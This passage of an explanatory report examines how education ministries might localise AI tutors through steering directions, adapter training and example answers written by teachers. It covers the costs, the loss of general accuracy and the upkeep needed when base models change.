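The effect is too large to be chance, but the figures are probably somewhat high because Said and Shock chose the best strength for each country using the same answers they report. Precision was poorer at lower strengths. At one setting, the direction for Ghana produced Nigerian content as often as Ghanaian content, each in about 39 per cent of answers. The experiment also lacks the most practical comparison, simply telling Gemma to write about Ghana, which might work just as well with almost no effort.

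The scores are also based on references to a country, regardless of what the answer says about it. Suppose Ama in Accra asks whether to lend her brother the money she has saved. A steered tutor might tell her to refuse, keep saving alone and treat herself to *waakye*, a Ghanaian dish of rice and beans. That answer would count as Ghanaian, although it reflects the same view of money and family as the American lesson about Emily's bicycle. Advice to talk to an aunt and agree a repayment date with her brother might fit many Ghanaian families better, but it would score nothing unless it mentioned something recognisably Ghanaian. Said and Shock measured something close to surface localisation, and they do not claim to have given the model a Ghanaian outlook.

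Dang and colleagues tried to steer the values of three small models directly, moving them towards Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam on Inglehart and Welzel's map. They took the steering directions from pairs of opposite choices in everyday dilemmas. Pushing a model along one of the map's two axes also moved it 72 to 81 per cent as far along the other, so they could not shift the two separately.

This may not be a fault in the method, since people's values are linked too, but it limits what a ministry could control. An attempt to make a tutor more respectful of authority could also change how it writes about trust or political protest. Steering also made the models somewhat less accurate on a general knowledge test. Gemma's score fell from 61 to 56 per cent with steering alone, and to 53 per cent with the strongest combination of steering and prompts.

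### Cost, control and upkeep for a ministry

Computing is the cheapest part of most of this work. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained each adapter in under fifteen minutes, and Said and Shock spent about $1,000 on computing for both of their experiments. Training on billions of tokens takes much more computing power. Yu and colleagues used up to 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips at once, more than a single education ministry is likely to own. But their models are free to download, so a ministry could start from one of them.

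People cost more. If one teacher writes each example answer and a second checks it, taking twenty minutes in total, 2,000 examples would take about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work. The ministry would also have to pay regional markers, and engineers to run the model once it was in schools.

A ministry that downloads a model can decide when to replace it, whereas an app's provider can change the app's model overnight. Officials could approve one version and keep it for several years, much like an edition of a textbook. But local training is harder to inspect than a system prompt, because an adapter is a file of numbers, and officials would have to ask the model many questions to find out what the adapter does. They could still read the example answers used to train it, which is a good reason to publish them.

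A ministry that keeps the same model for years will eventually fall behind. When it changes the base model, its adapters and steering directions will generally stop working, because they are adjustments to one particular model's numbers. A steering direction for Gemma 4 31B is a list of 5,376 numbers, and in a different model the list might have the wrong length or represent something else. The ministry would have to repeat the training, then test the tutor again in every region.

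*AfriqueLLM* compared the effects of local training and a newer base model on scores in the twenty African languages. The small Qwen 3 model averaged 31.5 before local training and 54.9 after it. Its successor, Qwen 3.5, averaged 46.0 without local training, so changing models alone would have brought about 60 per cent of the improvement. Local training raised Qwen 3.5's average to 57.1, only slightly above that of the locally trained Qwen 3, and the mathematics score was lower until the researchers added more mathematics and code. These scores measure language and school skills. It is unknown whether a new base model would also be closer to local values, and it could equally undo a change that an adapter had made.

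The teachers' example answers and test questions are the only parts that can be reused with any model, so a ministry should pay for those first. It could put a few of the answers in a system prompt and check how much they improve the tutor. If teachers still found the same faults, the ministry could train an adapter on the full set of answers and keep the old version running until the new one had passed the test questions in every region.
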